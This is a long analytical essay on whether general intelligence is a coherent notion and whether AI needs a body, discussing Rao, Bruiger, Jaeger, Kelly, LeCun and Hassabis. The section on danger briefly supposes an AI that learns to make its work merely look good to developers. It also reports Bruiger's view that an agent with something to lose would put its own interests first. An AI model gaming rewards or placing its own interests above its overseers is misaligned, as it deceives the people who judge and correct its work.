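# Whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, and what that implies for the claim that AI must develop through interaction with the physical world

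## The two questions and the terms they use

General intelligence is a capacity to perform or learn well across many different kinds of task. People usually credit humans, but not pocket calculators, with this capacity, because the same person can cook, argue, read a map and learn a new trade. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with that capacity, usually at human breadth or beyond. Companies and governments now make large decisions with AGI in mind. Yet Mitchell (2024) pointed out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers still dispute what the term means and whether it means anything coherent.

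This dispute involves two separate questions. The question of generality is whether generality is a non-arbitrary property that minds have to different degrees. Generality here means the range of tasks a system can handle, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. If we rank minds by adding up their weighted scores on a list of tasks, the ranking is arbitrary if an equally sensible list would reverse the order of two minds, because the order then depends on the choice of list.

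Those who deny that general intelligence is a coherent concept object to different things. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that some systems achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments than others do, and they call chess machines narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure. They deny only that this breadth allows a "nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". Rao (2022), in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further and lists "general intelligence" among what he calls pseudo-traits, words that refer to something real but too vaguely to reason with. Others hold that intelligence is task-relative, meaning that a system is intelligent only with respect to stated tasks or environments.

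The question of the body is whether an AI must develop by acting in the physical world, or in a simulation faithful enough that what the system learns inside it holds outside. This is separate from whether a definition of AGI requires a body. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions and finds that some leave out physical tasks while others demand them. One example of a physical task is the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A system needs some sort of body to take that test, but it might have learned what it knows in many different ways.

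A body can also matter for persuading people that a system is an AGI. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI requires a body. They also argue that most discerning researchers would not believe in an AGI until it had run a robot successfully in the real world for an extended period. One could accept this prediction about researchers and still reject the requirement. Finally, some writers treat the body as part of what intelligence is. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes an embodiment constraint, according to which physical limits, metabolic cost and the coupling of senses to movement partly make up intelligence and are not just accidents of its human form. The paper concedes that the available evidence does not establish the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence.

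### Three senses of general intelligence

The oldest of the three senses is statistical. Psychologists give a large group of people a battery of mental tests and find that those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The g factor is a statistical factor that accounts for much of this correlation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review critics who object that the correlations can also be explained without a single common cause. More important here, g concerns differences among the people who took the tests. It doesn't describe what they all share, and nobody can compute it for one machine on its own.

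General intelligence can also mean breadth of present ability, the range of tasks a system can do now. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this sense. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) quotes the paper's starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and objects that a large enough look-up table could in principle do the same. The table is a useful extreme case because it would have as much breadth as its makers wrote into it but could not learn anything.

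The remaining sense is the ability to learn new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet's well-known 2019 definition treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had. Prior knowledge matters because someone who solves a new kind of puzzle after ten years of similar puzzles has shown less learning ability than a newcomer who solves it in the same time.

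Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the same contrast to sort published definitions of AGI. One axis separates systems that can do tasks straight away from systems that can learn to do them. The other is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Two people can therefore use "AGI" in senses that differ on both axes. Neither axis specifies how strong the system has to be. A mind could in principle be as broad as a human one and weaker at everything, which is why some writers resist using "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms.

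Transfer is the application of what a system learned in one task or environment to another. If every skill transferred fully to every other, breadth would follow almost automatically from learning. But Bruiger (2021) writes in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that skill at one sort of problem carries over to some extent, though not necessarily equally well to all tasks. Training on one task can even make a system worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer.

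A chess program, a person and a language model (a system that developers train to predict text) show that something can fit one sense of "general intelligence" without fitting another. The best chess programs beat every human at chess, but in an example from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, even the cleverest could not find its way to city hall. Some of these programs learned the game by playing against themselves, but they learned only within one set of rules, and Tan and Jaiswal cite work in which simple rule changes or unusual opposing strategies disrupted such programs' play. An adult human has a fairly modest stock of skills at any given moment. Most people cannot read an X-ray or land an aeroplane, but many could learn to do either in a few years. A psychologist could also place them on the g factor relative to other people.

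Language models are a difficult case. They can answer exam questions in law, mathematics and programming, a range few people can match. But Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, observe that large language models have only two time scales: a long and expensive pretraining, then a period of use in which the weights (the numbers that store what the network has learned) do not change. A model can still use information from the current conversation, but people disagree about whether learning must cause a lasting change, and so about whether this counts as learning.

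Language models also score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such scores may correlate with wider abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that any such correlation holds, at best, in one species, so it does not justify the same inference about a machine. Of the three, the language model ranks first in breadth across written tasks, but the person probably ranks first in how much they retain from a month of practice at something new. The g factor applies only to the person, whom it ranks against other people.

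### From text to robots

People who say that an AI needs "the world" can mean very different amounts of contact with it. Text gives the least. Developers assemble a fixed collection of documents, the model learns to predict what comes next in them, and nothing it does changes what it reads afterwards. For this reason, *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) describes the basic training of language models as essentially static, but adds that later training on the reactions of human users introduces a limited kind of interaction.

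Passive video adds sights, motion and the order in which events happen, but the learner still only watches. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, which Paolo and colleagues recount, shows why watching and acting deserve separate places on the scale. Two kittens shared a carousel that gave them both the same visual input. One could move it by its own efforts while the other rode along, and only the active kitten developed normal vision. The experiment shows that the same visual input can affect young animals differently, but it leaves open whether a machine learner that only watched would suffer in the same way.

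The next grade is interaction, a loop in which a system's actions change what it observes next. It does not require a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine a language model on a server that browses the internet, writes and runs its own code, keeps files as a memory, and tries to earn a set sum of money in a fixed time. A cooperative human moves the money and handles identity checks, but all the ideas must come from the model. Each action the model takes changes what it observes next, although it has no limbs or location. Chess programs that improve through self-play also belong at this grade, though their environment is much smaller.

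A virtual body adds a position in a simulated space, along with sensors and moving parts constrained by simulated physics. The simulation also counts as a close replica if what the agent learns in it transfers to the physical world. A cartoon-like game can give an agent a virtual body while falling far short of that standard.

The physical robot is at the far end of the scale. Tan and Jaiswal describe its world as one that runs in real time, never repeats exactly and resists control. Some devices, such as smart glasses, are hard to place on the scale because they perceive the physical world from the wearer's head but depend on the wearer to move. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) still counts wearable agents as embodied, alongside robots. A few writers think embodiment requires more than a robot's body. Bruiger argues that a system has a body in the full sense only if its continued existence depends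 on its surroundings, so that what happens there matters to the system itself. He thinks that neither today's robots nor computer simulations of bodies meet this condition.

"Embodiment" also has several meanings. Paolo and colleagues apply the word to a network router that senses traffic, learns from it and adapts. Ma and Narayanan reserve it for spatial presence in the physical world, which a program acting only on data lacks. Fellous and colleagues include simulated bodies. Some apparent disagreements about whether AI needs embodiment are therefore disagreements about what the word covers, such as whether the router counts. The plainest usage keeps "embodiment" for having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, and "virtual embodiment" for the same thing in a simulated world.

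### Inductive bias, grounding and world models

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learner to prefer some generalisations from its data over others. Most people shown the numbers 2, 4, 6 continue with 8, although infinitely many rules fit those three numbers. The preference for the simple rule comes from the person, since the data alone cannot supply it. A learner with no such preferences would have no reason to expect any particular number next. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that machines likewise need assumptions about the class of problems at hand to improve their performance.

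Grounding is the link between symbols and the things outside the symbol system that they stand for. A speaker who can pick a lemon out of a bowl has grounded the word "lemon", while someone who knows only which words appear near it may not have. Ma and Narayanan require the link to be consistent and causal, so that the rules of the outside environment constrain what the symbols can mean. They do not require the environment to be physical, so a file that a program can open, change and lose might ground a word as well as a lemon does.

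A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A system with one can try out a plan internally before carrying it out. How much a world model requires is contested. Goldfeder and colleagues want a compact representation that captures how the environment behaves, which they distinguish from predicting every pixel of the next image. Under a weaker definition, which appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, a system needs only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Such a system could show that it has a world model by answering questions in text.

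### Four possible combinations

Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four combinations. All four are conceivable, and each has someone who holds it or comes close.

| | An AI needs a body to develop | An AI can develop without a body |
|---|---|---|
| **General intelligence is a coherent notion** | Fellous and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| **General intelligence is not a coherent notion** | Bruiger | Goldfeder and colleagues |

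So someone who rejects the concept of general intelligence needs a further premise to show that AI must have a body, as does someone who accepts the concept and wants to show that AI can do without one.

Some placements in the table are less certain than others. Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that a body is needed, and they would accept a simulated one. Chen and colleagues hold that present AI already has human-level intelligence. Their place in the table follows from that claim, because the language models they have in mind never had bodies. Bruiger finds that concepts of intelligence lack coherence, and thinks that pursuing autonomy and general capability in machines leads towards re-creating the bodily condition of an organism. Rao takes a similar position, but explicitly says that being robot-like is only one way for a machine to have an experience of a world.

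The entry for Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is the least certain. They deny outright that human intelligence is general, but they never state that an AI can do without a body. They propose using world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and they do not list a body as a requirement. Tan and Jaiswal had already noticed that LeCun's earlier papers on world models hardly mention a body.

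Other writers address only one of the questions, so they have no cell. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue about generality but do not discuss the body. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body, but they define intelligence by motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience, not by breadth across tasks.

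## The view that general intelligence is not a real trait and AI must develop in a world

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao argues against the fear of superintelligent machines in his essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He rejects "general intelligence" as a pseudo-trait, along with "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality" and "self-awareness". He also claims that an AI would have to experience something like a world before anyone had reason to fear it in a special way. "Hyperanthropomorphism" is his name for the habit of taking a trait people see in themselves, imagining a "super" version of it and attributing that version to a machine.

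Rao compares these words to the dragons on old sea maps. Sailors did face dangers, such as storms and sharks, but spells against dragons didn't help with them. He grants that some philosophers use the terms well, usually by giving them narrower meanings. He also doesn't object to calling a chip that beats people at arithmetic a "simple intelligence". But he thinks anyone who goes on to speak of general intelligence has to show that it coherently extends the simple kind, and that people skip this step.

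One reason to expect such an extension is that a computer is a universal machine, able to run any program given enough time and memory. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, argued that computability is well defined, but that a machine that is universal in this sense need not be generally intelligent. He did not count humans as general intelligences either.

Rao (2026), in *Commodity Intelligence*, traces the appeal of the term "general intelligence" to two meanings of "general". Knowledge can be general in the sense of widely available, as in a general-knowledge quiz, and language models have a great deal of it. He thinks people then confuse this sense with "universal". He points out that models do worse outside their training data and as that data ages. These are good reasons to deny that any model is universal, but they don't rule out the comparative claim, which Chilson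 and Schwitzgebel accept, that one system can be broader than another.

### Why more computing power is not more of everything

According to Rao, the fear of superintelligence depends on extrapolating from one measurable quantity to a whole mind. If a program thinks thirty moves ahead in a game and a person thinks two ahead, people conclude that the program has more intelligence and that next year's program will have more still. They then assume that sentience and intention increase along with it, give the imagined result a name such as AGI, and discuss what it would want.

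His counterexample is a printed bus timetable, which by this measure would count as thinking a thousand moves ahead. The example shows that counting moves is a poor measure of intelligence, but a Go program still has an ability that the timetable lacks. The program can work out a reply to a position it has never met, while the timetable cannot respond to a closed road.

Rao's objection is more convincing about experience than about ability. If a system has no experience, adding processors gives no obvious reason to expect any. But people can measure whether more computing power improves many abilities together, and the essay includes no such measurements.

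### What Rao means by a worldlike experience

Rao builds on a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. There is "something it is like to be" an animal if it has a coherent experience of its own. Rao thinks special fears of an AI make sense only if there is something it is like to be that AI and its experience gives it a stronger hold on reality than ours gives us.

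Rao accepts for the sake of argument that computation could produce experience, although he doubts it. If a surgeon replaced a salamander's brain cells one at a time with silicon circuits that did the same job, he sees no good reason why the animal's experience would have to disappear or have to persist. So he treats a robot salamander with experience as a sensible possibility. He picked a salamander because it is not clever, and he thinks having experience has little to do with intelligence.

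Rao begins his account of where experience comes from with infants, whose perceptions are confused at first. By about five, a child has sorted them into self and not-self, keeps some sort of map of both, and recognises other minds. Rao thinks children succeed at this because there really is a world out there, and it really does divide that way. The world also has regularities that a learner can use to find the edge of its own body. Hands and mouths explore nearby things in three dimensions, the view of things further off changes predictably as the child moves, and the night sky looks flat. Rao calls experience with this kind of order worldlike, and he holds that an experience is worldlike exactly to the extent that there is something it is like to be the one having it.

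In his view, the text and images of the internet lack this order. He says they are not "about" anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. At best, a model trained on them might have something like a dream, with a sense of time from the order in which the data arrived but no space, distance or body.

This is the weakest step in the essay. A repair manual is about something because somebody wrote it about an engine, and Rao himself describes the internet as partly a heap of sensations recorded from the world. His argument depends on the claim that a learner cannot recover the order of the world from that heap. That claim is testable, and Rao has since partly retreated from it. He now says that many fields are "unexpectedly playable", meaning that they contain enough regularity for a system to get further with poor-looking data than people expected. One of his examples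 is recovering three-dimensional shape from large collections of flat photographs, though his earlier essay listed space and distance among the things internet training left out. He can still deny that such a system experiences anything, but he needs a different reason.

### Robots, games and the missing link

Rao names two properties that robots can have but language models such as GPT-3 (2020) lack. Situatedness means having a position in space and time, with a boundary between the system and everything else. Embodiment, in his sense, also requires the system to care about the matter inside that boundary, perhaps by protecting it. He calls these properties only "partially sufficient" for experience.

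Rao allows that an AI could have worldlike experience without a robot body if its training were structured in some other way. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which went from random play against itself to beating human players at Go. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, in a very limited way. The essay does not discuss simulated physical worlds, but someone who accepts the Go board has little reason to rule them out, since Go has no physics. So the claim that AI must develop in the physical world, or in a close replica of it, is stronger than anything Rao argues for. He thinks an AI would need worldlike experience to deserve special fear, but not to be useful.

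AlphaGo Zero doesn't fit Rao's account very well. He lists maps of self and world among the elements of a child's experience, yet AlphaGo Zero has no body to protect, and he notes that a game of Go has no difference between map and territory. If self-play is enough for a little experience, then a language model that also learns by writing programs, running them and seeing what happens seems to qualify at least as well. Rao considers only language models that learn from a fixed collection of data.

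In 2021 and 2026, Rao rejects the concept of general intelligence without saying that an AI needs a body. Only his 2022 essay connects this rejection to the need for a world. It argues that intelligence has to belong to someone, and that only a being with worldlike experience is a someone. His main support for the first claim is Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue, which works because a colour is not the kind of thing that could be intelligent. A computer program may differ from a colour in that respect, and Rao has already counted a chip with no experience as a simple intelligence.

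### Whether danger depends on experience

Rao expects AI to cause harm, for example through killer drones, wrong diagnoses from X-rays and trading algorithms that lose billions, but he regards these as ordinary engineering risks. He thinks alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones, would become a distinct problem only for an AI with worldlike experience and some "super" trait. He considers such an AI about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real.

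Someone who fears advanced AI can accept many of his points. Words like "sentience" do muddle public debate, the language models of 2022 had a shallow grasp of many things they wrote about, and whether AGI needs a body is an open question. But the usual argument for danger requires only a system that can plan, understands its situation well enough to predict how people will respond, and can act, for example through a web browser. If developers reward the system for work that looks good to them, it may learn to make its work look good even when it isn't what they want. This can happen whether or not the system is conscious.

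Rao could reply that a system without worldlike experience would be too confused to be very dangerous. He compares the threat from such a system to that of a psychotic person with a brick. But this is a prediction about competence, which people can test without settling whether a system experiences anything. A system with a poor picture of the world could also do damage while pursuing its goal, and developers who fixed its obvious mistakes might miss less visible ones.

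Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* discusses an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warns that false narratives could mislead both the agents and the people interpreting them. It also describes a fictional robot whose nonsensical religion still leads it to maintain its equipment exactly as it should. A system can therefore act competently while being badly wrong about why its actions work, so a distorted picture of the world would not guarantee that the system is harmless.

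The comparison with ordinary engineering is also weak for failures that spread or can't be reversed. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because the damage is local and they can build the next bridge differently. But many copies of one AI could run at once with the same flaw. Trading algorithms, which are on Rao's list, are a closer comparison, since losses can spread through connected markets and traders often have reasons to keep taking the risk. If the first serious AI failure were irreversible, nobody could learn from it in the usual way, though this doesn't show that such a failure is likely.

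If powerful AI needed a robot body, people could build one. When a reader of the essay raised this possibility, Rao replied that such an AI would still be an ordinary engineering risk, closer to sharks or the virus behind COVID-19 than to a superior mind. He argued that the world is hard to act in, so an agent with a hundred times more computing power than a human would not be a hundred times more capable. He also thinks returns to computing power level off and humans are already close to that point, which might be partly why evolution has produced nothing cleverer. But evolution could have stopped for another reason, such as the biological demands of large brains, which would not limit a machine in the same way.

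### Bruiger on organisms and their needs

Bruiger draws on biology for a more demanding idea of what AI would need. He begins by arguing that people use the word "intelligence" circularly. They see clever behaviour, infer a capacity behind it, and then explain the behaviour by the capacity. He likens this to Molière's joke about the sleeping potion that works because of its "dormitive principle". Tests do not remove the circularity, because a test can be no more general than the tasks in it, and for any agent somebody could design a test that it would fail.

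Bruiger defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive, and every living species has enough of it for its niche. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favours general abilities mainly where conditions keep changing, and humans evolved to cope with an unusually wide range of conditions. A universal intelligence would need a universal environment, and Bruiger doubts that this idea means anything. But his account still allows for degrees of generality. If humans cope with a wider range of conditions than most animals do, they are more general in that respect, even if no creature is universal.

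Bruiger then argues that a machine's goals and intelligence belong to its makers until the machine has something to lose. An organism is autopoietic, or self-producing, which means it keeps rebuilding itself out of what it takes from its surroundings. It dies if it stops, so things matter to it. Food works as a reward for a dog because the dog already needs to eat. A program's "reward" is a number that its developers chose, and Bruiger thinks it makes no difference to the program.

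A robot has a body, but it does not produce itself. Bruiger thinks that evolving software in a computer and then loading it into a robot would not solve this, because natural selection works on whole physical individuals. To imitate it, engineers would have to build and destroy generations of robots. Even a machine that repaired itself would probably consist of parts that could not, whereas an organism's cells also maintain themselves. He qualifies his verdict against robots and simulations with "so far", so he does not rule out a machine that meets his standard.

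Bruiger argues from his claim that general intelligence is not a real trait to his claim that AI must develop in a world. He says people took the idea of intelligence from living things, whose needs determine what counts as success. Without needs, nothing determines this, so a machine could have general intelligence of its own only if it had its own needs. But this conclusion follows partly from his defining intelligence in terms of survival, since only something that can die can be good at surviving.

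Bruiger's comparison with flight also counts against his argument. He says that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because both serve a creature's wish to get somewhere. But an aeroplane serves its passengers' wish without having one of its own, and a machine might solve a wide range of problems for people in the same way. Bruiger leaves open whether general intelligence could be a tool or whether only agents can have it. He also accepts that engineers can make a self-driving car reliable by steady refinement, without giving it any stake in the outcome.

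His argument gives some support to the claim that an AI with its own purposes would need an organism's dependence on its environment, but it does not show that a broadly capable AI would need this too. This fits his advice to build powerful tools but not artificial agents, because an agent with something to lose would put its own interests before ours.

### Jaeger on large and small worlds

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) also starts from self-production but does not reject general intelligence. Jaeger defines it by seven abilities: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks that living things can have all seven, but that programmers can formalise only reasoning, problem solving and part of learning.

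His main example of self-production is a single cell. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble correctly only in the right chemical conditions. The cell maintains those conditions with membranes and transport proteins it has made, so each part of the process depends on the others. A computer, by contrast, is designed to keep software separate from hardware. It can run a new program without being rebuilt, and a stored program remains intact while the machine is off.

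Jaeger concludes from this that organisms live in a "large world" and algorithms in a "small world", terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a starting state, a target and a finite set of possible steps between them, as in chess. Organisms mostly face problems that nobody has defined for them. An organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve such a problem. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general, because it would need a well-defined search for what is relevant, and it can't define that search without already knowing what is relevant. He says bacteria manage because they have evolved mechanisms for distinguishing food from poison.

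Jaeger does not think a robot body solves this. The robot's camera and motors reach the program through interfaces that engineers designed, so the program still deals only in coded data, whereas an organism makes its own sense organs. He accepts that a program can imitate self-production but expects any such simulation to be incomplete, based partly on mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that he does not set out. He thinks an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware for its own purposes to escape its small world. He predicts that AGI, if it ever arrives, will come out of a biological laboratory.

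The bacterium is an awkward example for Jaeger. Its mechanism for detecting what is relevant came from selection over many generations, not from working it out for itself, and training might leave a program with a comparable mechanism. Jaeger can correctly answer that someone else chose the target of the training, but that concerns who set the goal, not whether the program can tell what matters to it. His argument about sensors has a similar gap, because engineers fix the format of a camera's output but do not decide what will appear in front of it. An animal does grow its own eyes, but Jaeger would need a further argument to show that this difference in origin limits what a machine can learn.

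He also claims that algorithms cannot compete with people at solving ill-defined problems or interpreting ambiguous information. Anyone can test this by giving a system vague requests and seeing what it does. He claims separately that whatever a program does, it only mimics intelligence, and success on a test cannot count against that. This second claim may be true, but it puts no limit on what programs can do.

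Jaeger thinks general intelligence is real, so his argument that AI needs more than a body does not depend on denying it. Like Rao, he dismisses superintelligence, but he calls regulation urgent because present systems are used deceptively, as with programs that people cannot tell from a human being.

### What each would accept as enough

| | Is general intelligence real? | Would a robot be enough? | Would a simulated world be enough? |
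|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | Not as people usually use the term | It is one promising route | Not discussed, but he half accepts self-play at Go |
| Bruiger | Only if the concept stays tied to living things | Not so far, because nothing matters to it | Not so far |
| Jaeger | Yes, in organisms | Not if it runs on a standard digital computer | No |

Suppose a robot with very little built-in knowledge spent ten years in a family home and learned to talk, cook and plan a holiday. Rao would have to seriously consider whether it had worldlike experience. Bruiger would ask whether it had anything to lose. If it ran on an ordinary computer, Jaeger would still call its cooking and conversation mimicry, even though it had learned both by acting in the physical world.

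## The view that all intelligence is specialised and what matters is adapting quickly

Like Rao, another group of writers rejects the concept of general intelligence, but they don't ask whether a machine has experiences or anything to lose. They hold that every mind, including the human one, is specialised. In the most recent version of their view, what matters is how quickly a system can learn something new, so they would mainly want to know why that robot needed ten years.

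Kevin Kelly, a writer at the technology magazine Wired, gave a popular version of this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium in 2017. He objects to charts that place a small animal at one end of a line and a genius further along, with AI about to pass both, as if intelligence, like loudness, varied along a single dimension. He compares these charts to the ladder of evolution, which he calls unscientific because every living species is equally evolved. He also doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which a person could not. Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

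That conclusion is too strong. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball. The position takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at all of them. Suppose one mind scores 9, 8 and 7 on three abilities and another scores 3, 4 and 2. The first ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. If the second mind scored 3, 4 and 8, the order would depend on the weights, and Kelly would have a point. Humans and squirrels are probably like this second pair. A reader of the blog fairly pointed out that people know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no agreed list for intelligence.

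Kelly (2015) had also conceded, in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, that human intelligence can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds people have met. That is a claim about degrees of generality, and his 2017 essay doesn't refute it.

Kelly also argues that a mind that does everything would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and very good at none, because engineers can't optimize every feature at once. This is plausible when two designs have the same resources. But a phone can take better pictures than an old dedicated camera because the phone has much better parts. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking do not limit artificial minds in the same way. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from a few meals a day. A machine will face trade-offs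 of its own, but even its weaker abilities could exceed ours.

### Chess and the limits people don't notice

Goldfeder and colleagues state the idea more technically. They think people call humans general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, reason abstractly and do much else, and humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. They call both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. Evolution made us good at what helped our ancestors survive, and we think we are general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

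Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player in history, but a programmer can fairly easily write software that plays far better. So Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans in general are bad at it. LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, attributes this weakness to the brain's limited memory and its slowness at searching through possible moves. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that if human intelligence were general, a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess.

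The gadget shows that humans play chess badly compared with computers, but it doesn't show that chess is outside the range of things humans can learn, since Carlsen learned it. Generality concerns that range, and the gadget's range is much narrower than Carlsen's because it can only play chess. The paper's other example, echolocation, has the same problem. Bats are far better at it than people, but some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues.

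Using blind spots as evidence is also somewhat odd, since nobody can perceive them. People did notice that they were slow at searching through chess moves, and they built machines to do it. That limitation may be a small part of what we're missing, but we can't tell from the known examples how large the rest is.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general and universal intelligence

LeCun was attacking the term AGI well before the paper appeared. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports a lecture in which LeCun said he hated the term. He went further in December 2025, saying on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence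 with universal intelligence.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. A universal intelligence, in the sense at issue, would act intelligently in every environment a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis claims only that brains are extremely general, and he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he describes the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning universal machines of the kind Rao discussed. He infers that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

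The inference skips a step, because being able to carry out any procedure is different from being able to learn it. A new laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but it learns nothing until somebody installs software that learns. A person with unlimited paper could work through a chess program by hand and eventually find better moves than Carlsen, though every game would take far too long to be practical. If brains are approximate Turing machines, they can in principle carry out any computable task, as a laptop can, so this can't be what makes a brain more general than a laptop.

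Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines, and that it wouldn't matter if they were, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly made much the same reply in 2017 to people who expected computers to copy human minds.

A rough calculation shows how small a fraction of possible tasks a brain could do. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer to every possible combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations, so there are about 2^(10^30) different tasks. A brain that could store 10^15 bits would have at most 2^(10^15) different states, so it could contain the answers to practically none of them. But the fraction is also practically zero for a squirrel, and for any machine that anyone could build. The calculation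 rules out universal intelligence, which Hassabis was not defending, and gives no reason to doubt that humans are more general than squirrels.

Nearly all of these tasks also have no pattern, so the only way to learn one would be to memorise the whole list of answers. LeCun makes a related point when he tells Manyika that almost everything will count as random under any measure of complexity. Few people would care about being unable to solve such problems, and it seems strange to call a mind narrow for that reason.

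Neither argument addresses how many kinds of problem with some pattern in them a system can learn in a reasonable time, which is what people care about. Hassabis has better evidence on this than his Turing-machine argument. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. According to the paper, humans adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Either that range is very wide, since it includes designing aeroplanes, or people also adapt well outside it.

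### The case against definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for defining the goal of AI research: the goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and researchers must be able to measure progress towards the goal. They argue that the best-known definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these conditions.

No system could feasibly meet a definition that requires strong performance on every computable task. The paper cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about how learning methods compare on average across all possible problems, and adds an argument about energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

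The energy argument works if every task needs separate effort, but often the same effort helps with several tasks. Suppose learning to read takes 100 hours and each subject after that takes 10. Someone who learns to read once and then studies ten subjects spends 200 hours, while ten specialists who each learn to read and study one subject spend 1,100 between them. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they have a common structure. A broad learner therefore loses less when its tasks have more in common, and the tasks people care about may have a great deal in common.

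The paper argues that definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they describe a limited set of tasks as general. One such definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, and another, from Hassabis, requires the ability to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. The paper makes the same objection to Chollet's definition, because Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

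But "general" rarely means "without exception". A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. In response to the objection that this is only a quarrel about words, the paper argues that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe humans are general, they may aim only to copy humans, when AI could do useful things that no human can. That is a good reason to choose a more ambitious goal, but it doesn't make the old definitions contradictory.

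According to the paper, OpenAI's definition (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) is not measurable. Checking it would require a separate test for every kind of work, and new kinds keep appearing.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond them. It would not have to be good at all of these tasks at once. The paper measures SAI by how quickly it learns new skills, and says that testing skills one by one would never end.

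Measuring how quickly a system adapts still requires a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns to drive in 20 hours and to translate Finnish in 200, while another takes 200 hours to drive and 20 to translate. To say which adapts faster, someone has to decide how much each task matters and what the systems may know beforehand. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but the 17-year-old has already spent years watching traffic and moving around. A system with more chips might also need fewer hours than its rival but many more examples. The paper says systems should be compared under realistic resource limits, but it doesn't specify those limits.

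The word "utility" is a bigger problem. The paper counts tasks beyond human ability only if they have utility, so that an SAI doesn't have to learn endless pointless ones, but it doesn't define the word. It mentions economic value and social agreement as possible standards and says the choice makes little difference to its argument.

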